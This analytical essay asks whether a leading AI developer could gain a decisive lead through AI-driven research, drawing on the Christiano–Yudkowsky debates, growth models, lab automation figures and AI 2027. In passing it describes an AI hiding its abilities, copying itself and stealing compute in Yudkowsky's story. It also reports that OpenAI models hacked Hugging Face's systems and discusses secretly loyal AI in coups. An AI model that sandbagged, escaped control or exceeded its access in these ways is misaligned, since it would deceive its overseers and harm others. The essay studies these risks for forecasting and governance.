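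That rise implies a slope of about 0.38 on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Griliches's slope for Iowa was about 1, which meant hybrid corn took four years to go from 12% to 88%. At 0.38, the same climb takes between ten and eleven years. This estimate is very rough because rounding in the two percentages alone allows anything from about eight and a half to 14 years, and many businesses may never need AI. The estimated pace is slower than that of hybrid corn in Iowa but much faster than that of electric motors.

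Individuals have adopted AI faster. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and more than 900 million in February 2026, or about one person in nine worldwide. These figures include anyone who uses it at least once a week, so they don't measure how much each person uses it.

Spending is a better guide to how heavily AI is used, and it has grown much faster than the Census share. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its total for 2023 to 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on working hours are therefore out of date, although some customers, many of them programmers, can use AI heavily while change remains slow elsewhere.

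### Whether a dangerous AI needs users

In 2021 Christiano expected AI to earn trillions of dollars and change how goods such as robots, solar panels and computer chips are made before any AI could take over the world. He added that this needn't involve many people, because companies like Google could become a much larger part of the economy. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe.

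Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI ended the world. He thought regulation blocked most of what a moderately clever AI could offer. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was for permission to sell it. He thought the company that built the world-ending AI would also be able to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

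Yudkowsky therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow. They think this gives society time to adjust, but he thinks it means a dangerous prototype could appear while the economy still looks ordinary, so we would get no warning from the Census figures. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact grows, which depends much more on decisions about deployment.

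Programming was an early test. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's first coding model, would initially earn less than $10 million a year and that this would double each year. Yudkowsky made no firm forecast but said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as Codex. Revenue from coding assistants grew far faster than Christiano had guessed. Anthropic said in late 2025 that its own assistant was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year within six months of its general release. This growth fits Yudkowsky's view of regulation, but AI also became a large business well before it became decisive, as Christiano had expected.

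Christiano's prediction depends on people using AI as it becomes useful, especially in AI research. He said a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use it, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started.

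## Whether AI that does AI research would change the pattern

Competitors in older industries usually caught up because engineers changed jobs, traded advice, published papers and took products apart. If AI systems did most of the research into better AI, a single company might be able to block all these routes. AI systems can't resign and join a competitor, and the company could keep its papers and best models to itself. Each improvement would also help produce the next one sooner, so a lead of a few months might become decisive. On this view, the time competitors took to catch up in the past is a poor guide to what will happen once AI does most AI research.

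AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers use the term inconsistently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loosest definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, covers almost every technology in history. They prefer to ask when self-sustaining acceleration would occur, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if developers added no more researchers or chips.

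### Just below and just above the threshold

Christiano wrote in 2018 that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered by comparing two almost identical atomic piles, one just below the point where a chain reaction sustains itself and one just above. By analogy, he thought a mediocre self-improver might come only a month or even an hour before a great one.

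The comparison leaves out how long each generation takes. An atomic pile can go through 10,000 generations in less than an hour. If one round of AI improvement took a month, doubling at a multiplication factor of 1.001 would take about 58 years. Christiano made a similar objection in 2022. He expected AI research to pass the threshold well before takeoff without a dramatic effect, because progress driven by AI alone would at first be slow by human standards.

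He thought AI would take over from human researchers once it was about as fast as they were. In one of his examples, AI's output doubles every year while people do the research. After AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. He also guessed that the time an AI would need to complete the whole rise by itself halves each year. If so, a system that needs two years would arrive about four and a half years before one that needs a month, and would finish long before the faster one existed.

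A reader of the debate compared Yudkowsky's idea of AI to a steam locomotive with a missing part. People can push it at 1 km/h, and once someone fits the part it accelerates to 100, so it never travels steadily at 20. Another reader replied that real steam engines developed more as Christiano would expect. Early ones worked badly and could only pump water, and it took inventors a long time to build one that could move its own weight.

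Cunningham and colleagues' model supports part of each view. In its basic form, better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

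direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI's ability × effect of AI's ability on research) > 1.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI adds 0.8% to the pace of improvement. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the growth rate falls over time unless developers add people or chips. If the 0.8 rises to 1.2, the total becomes 1.1 and the growth rate rises over time.

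Yudkowsky was therefore right that a modest change can move a system from one kind of growth to the other. But just past the threshold, growth speeds up slowly at first. With a total of 1.1, each doubling in the efficiency of the algorithms raises the growth rate by only about 7%. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement makes later research more productive, which is another reason to consider timing. A sudden takeoff would require AI's effect on research to go well past the threshold quickly, perhaps because AI had learned to do the last step that was holding up the rest of the research.

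A system that passes the threshold may also fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to change and list possible shortages, including human judgement, data and computing power for experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point and adds energy and hardware to the list.

### Whether competitors could use the improvements

A fast rise in AI capability inside one company would give it a lasting lead only if others could not soon make the same improvements. Christiano gives one of the clearest statements of the view that they could not, though he doesn't hold it himself.

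In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger defended MIRI's long interest in the subject, arguing that the idea had been a good answer to people who thought AI could never far exceed humans. Christiano replied in a comment that AI's improvements to itself would be much like ordinary research, and that companies could share them as they share new network designs or training methods. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to believe that the improvements would be too unlike ordinary research for laboratories to share them this way.

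Soares replied that his expectations did not depend much on self-improvement, and that he and Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with others, such as the one that humans passed and chimpanzees did not. He did not address sharing. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about incompatible designs offers some basis for Christiano's summary, but nobody in the 2022 exchange defended the claim.

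So far Christiano's description fits better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano pointed out that AI systems were learning to program with much the same tools and style as people, whereas Yudkowsky imagined an AI with something like a special sense for code. Claude's changes to Anthropic's software are ordinary code that engineers can read, and could work just as well at another company.

But a competitor can use an improvement only if it learns of it or discovers it independently. Secrets may become easier to keep in one of three futures that Anthropic describes. In that future, according to The Decoder, people still set the direction, but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret for a century because so few people knew about them, and a developer with 100 staff would have far fewer people who could leave for a competitor than one with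 thousands. However, 100 people who left together could also do much more, if somebody paid for their chips.

The remaining staff may also understand less of what their AI systems discover. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company's automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of the agents' activity a week for further checks, and passed about 50 to people. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so these figures don't measure how well employees understand the research, but they suggest that people could read very little of the agents' work in full.

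### How much a few months would be worth

Let L be the imitation lag and D the time it takes the leader's AI to double on some measure. If a competitor follows the same path L months later, then

leader's advantage = 2^(L/D).

| Imitation lag (L) | Doubling time (D) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 times |

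If AI speeds up research but not copying, the same four-month lag becomes worth eight times as much. If it speeds up both equally, the advantage stays at a factor of two. The argument that history will stop being a guide therefore depends on AI speeding up copying less than research.

AI may help imitators too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test had become too easy to be useful. A competitor could use the same skill to catch up quickly on anything the leader publishes. The skill would help much less with a secret method, because the competitor would have no code or data to start from.

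The formula's result also depends on which quantity the leader is doubling. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. At that rate, a competitor four months behind could make up the gap by using only about 40% more computing power than the leader. If the halving time fell to one month, the same lag would require 16 times as much computing power as the leader, which few companies could afford.

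Hanson guessed that a system starting at the level of one person would need to double its ability about 33 times to take over the world. To do this within a four-month lead, the leader would have to double its AI's ability about every 3.7 days.

Smooth progress wouldn't necessarily keep competitors close. In Christiano's example, the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. If a competitor follows the same path four months behind, the leader is at about 1.3 times the competitor's level when AI takes over the research. That ratio grows to about 6 after the leader's fourth doubling, a little over 11 months later, and to about 21 after the sixth. Christiano's argument shows why the rise might be gradual at first, but competitors would stay close only if they also caught up faster as progress sped up.

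### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed measure published by a leading developer. As Mint explains, it rates work from AL0, which involves no AI, to AL5, which AI does without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

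Anthropic built the index from its own records, such as Slack messages. The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company progresses. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time needed for the other work at AL3, research would go about 2.4 times as fast.

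Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Either Claude saves less time on the AL3 work than in this example, or something else is holding research back. That something may be people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the time engineers need to review code has become the main constraint as Claude writes more of it. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would happen to his forecast if a human gatekeeper always limited the overall speed. Christiano answered that AI would then never double the pace of research, and his forecast would have been wrong.

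Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They found that each extra point of ability on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is about 9% per point, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. The index usually rises about 14 points a year, so gains of 9% per point would compound to make research about 3.3 times as productive over a year, compared with the 7.1 times needed.

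Those estimates could easily be wrong, since people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They add that AI might become much better at narrow tasks, such as making training more efficient, without improving as much at the broader work the economy needs. A company could then be far ahead in AI research while its products were only a little better than its competitors'.

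In his 2022 comment, Christiano also expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a middle estimate of about $1 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion, and customers presumably got more value than they paid for. This fits his forecast so far, since AI has not yet doubled the pace of AI research.

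### Models that stay inside the company

When a developer sells its best model, competitors can pay to use it, copy its answers and see what has become possible. If the developer keeps the model for its own researchers, only its own work speeds up. A developer's choice of whether to release a model can therefore determine which row of the table applies.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 fell between the two, since the company restricted the model but announced what it could do. METR found that the model could complete tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Despite the restriction, the model's skill at attacking software did not stay private for long. But an AI that is good at attacking software is probably also good at programming, and a company that restricts such a model for safety reasons can still use it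 to develop the next one.

A developer that keeps its models private gives up revenue, as Hanson argued of isolated projects. It can earn some of that revenue by selling a weaker model and keeping the stronger one, but then it has to divide its chips between serving customers and doing research.

Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how far ahead such a company was, because its public models could stay only a few months ahead of its competitors' while its true lead grew.

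### Theft in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* describes how these effects might combine. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps its best models inside and uses them to speed up its own research. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's progress on algorithms. Because the model can do AI research, the theft also gives China a team of researchers, something no spy could have taken from Harshaw or Los Alamos. But China has much less computing power to run them on, so its research remains slower.

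Later that year, OpenBrain's AI makes about a year's worth of ordinary progress every week. China is only about two months behind, but at that speed two months amounts to more than eight years of ordinary progress. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, and the US government gives it the computing power of other American developers, which strengthens its position against them.

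In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticised the scenario for letting the leading AI gain enormous powers while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if AI could produce such advanced technology, others could use slightly older AI to protect computers, detect new diseases and defend themselves in other ways. This is a good objection if the leader's advantage is two, since defenders would have most of the same tools. It is weaker if the advantage is 16 or more and the leader has released none of its recent models.

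Yudkowsky doubts that the leading company would control its AI at all. In a story he told in 2021, an AI hides its abilities from its developers, builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals computing power for more research. The company that created the most powerful AI would then not own it in any useful sense.

### From a lead to political power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what a few people could do with a large lead in AI. Leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers, officials and other staff, who can refuse to help. Advanced AI could replace many of these people. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI that openly obeys one leader, AI that someone has secretly trained to be loyal to them, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

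Employees who might refuse to help with a coup are often those who might take methods to a competitor. A company that replaced most of its researchers with AI would therefore keep its secrets better but also lose a check on its leaders.

The argument depends on either armies and governments relying heavily on AI or AI being able to defeat them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that reliance to take a long time to develop, for the same reasons that hospitals and factories adopt technology slowly. They also oppose policies that limit powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers. Davidson and his co-authors share the worry about exclusive access and recommend giving several groups access to powerful systems so that each can check the others. But wider access can help criminals, which is why Anthropic restricted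 Mythos Preview.

### Evaluators and slowdowns

Outside evaluators could reveal that a developer had a large hidden lead. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access to its systems and data comparable to employees'. The evaluators would presumably have to keep Anthropic's methods confidential. But competitors could learn from even a general warning that an advance was possible, as governments that wanted an atomic bomb learned from Hiroshima that one could be built. This gives developers a reason to limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

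British and American government institutes also test some models before release. Their staff could learn early that one company had a lead, and a government could use that knowledge to demand access, help another developer or protect the leader. Government access wouldn't necessarily shrink the lead, though more people would know about it.

A slowdown could reduce a leader's advantage, depending on who slows down. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and its AI doubles in ability every month, so its AI is 16 times as capable as its competitor's. If only the leader pauses for three months, its lead falls to one month and its AI is only twice as capable. If both pause, the leader's AI is still 16 times as capable afterward, unless the competitor has learned its methods in the meantime. If an agreement lengthened the doubling time to four months and competitors kept copying with a four-month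 lag, the leader's AI would eventually be only twice as capable.

The first case explains why a leader might not want to pause alone. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development worldwide, one that everyone could verify. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports that Sam Altman also urged a slower pace, but that he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought companies would manage this themselves. President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI's risks "a hoax".

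By then, OpenAI had paused some training on its own after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers knew about the pause because OpenAI announced it. They would find it much harder to check whether a competitor had stopped using an unreleased model for research, so an agreed slowdown would probably need inspectors with the kind of access that Anthropic has promised its evaluators.
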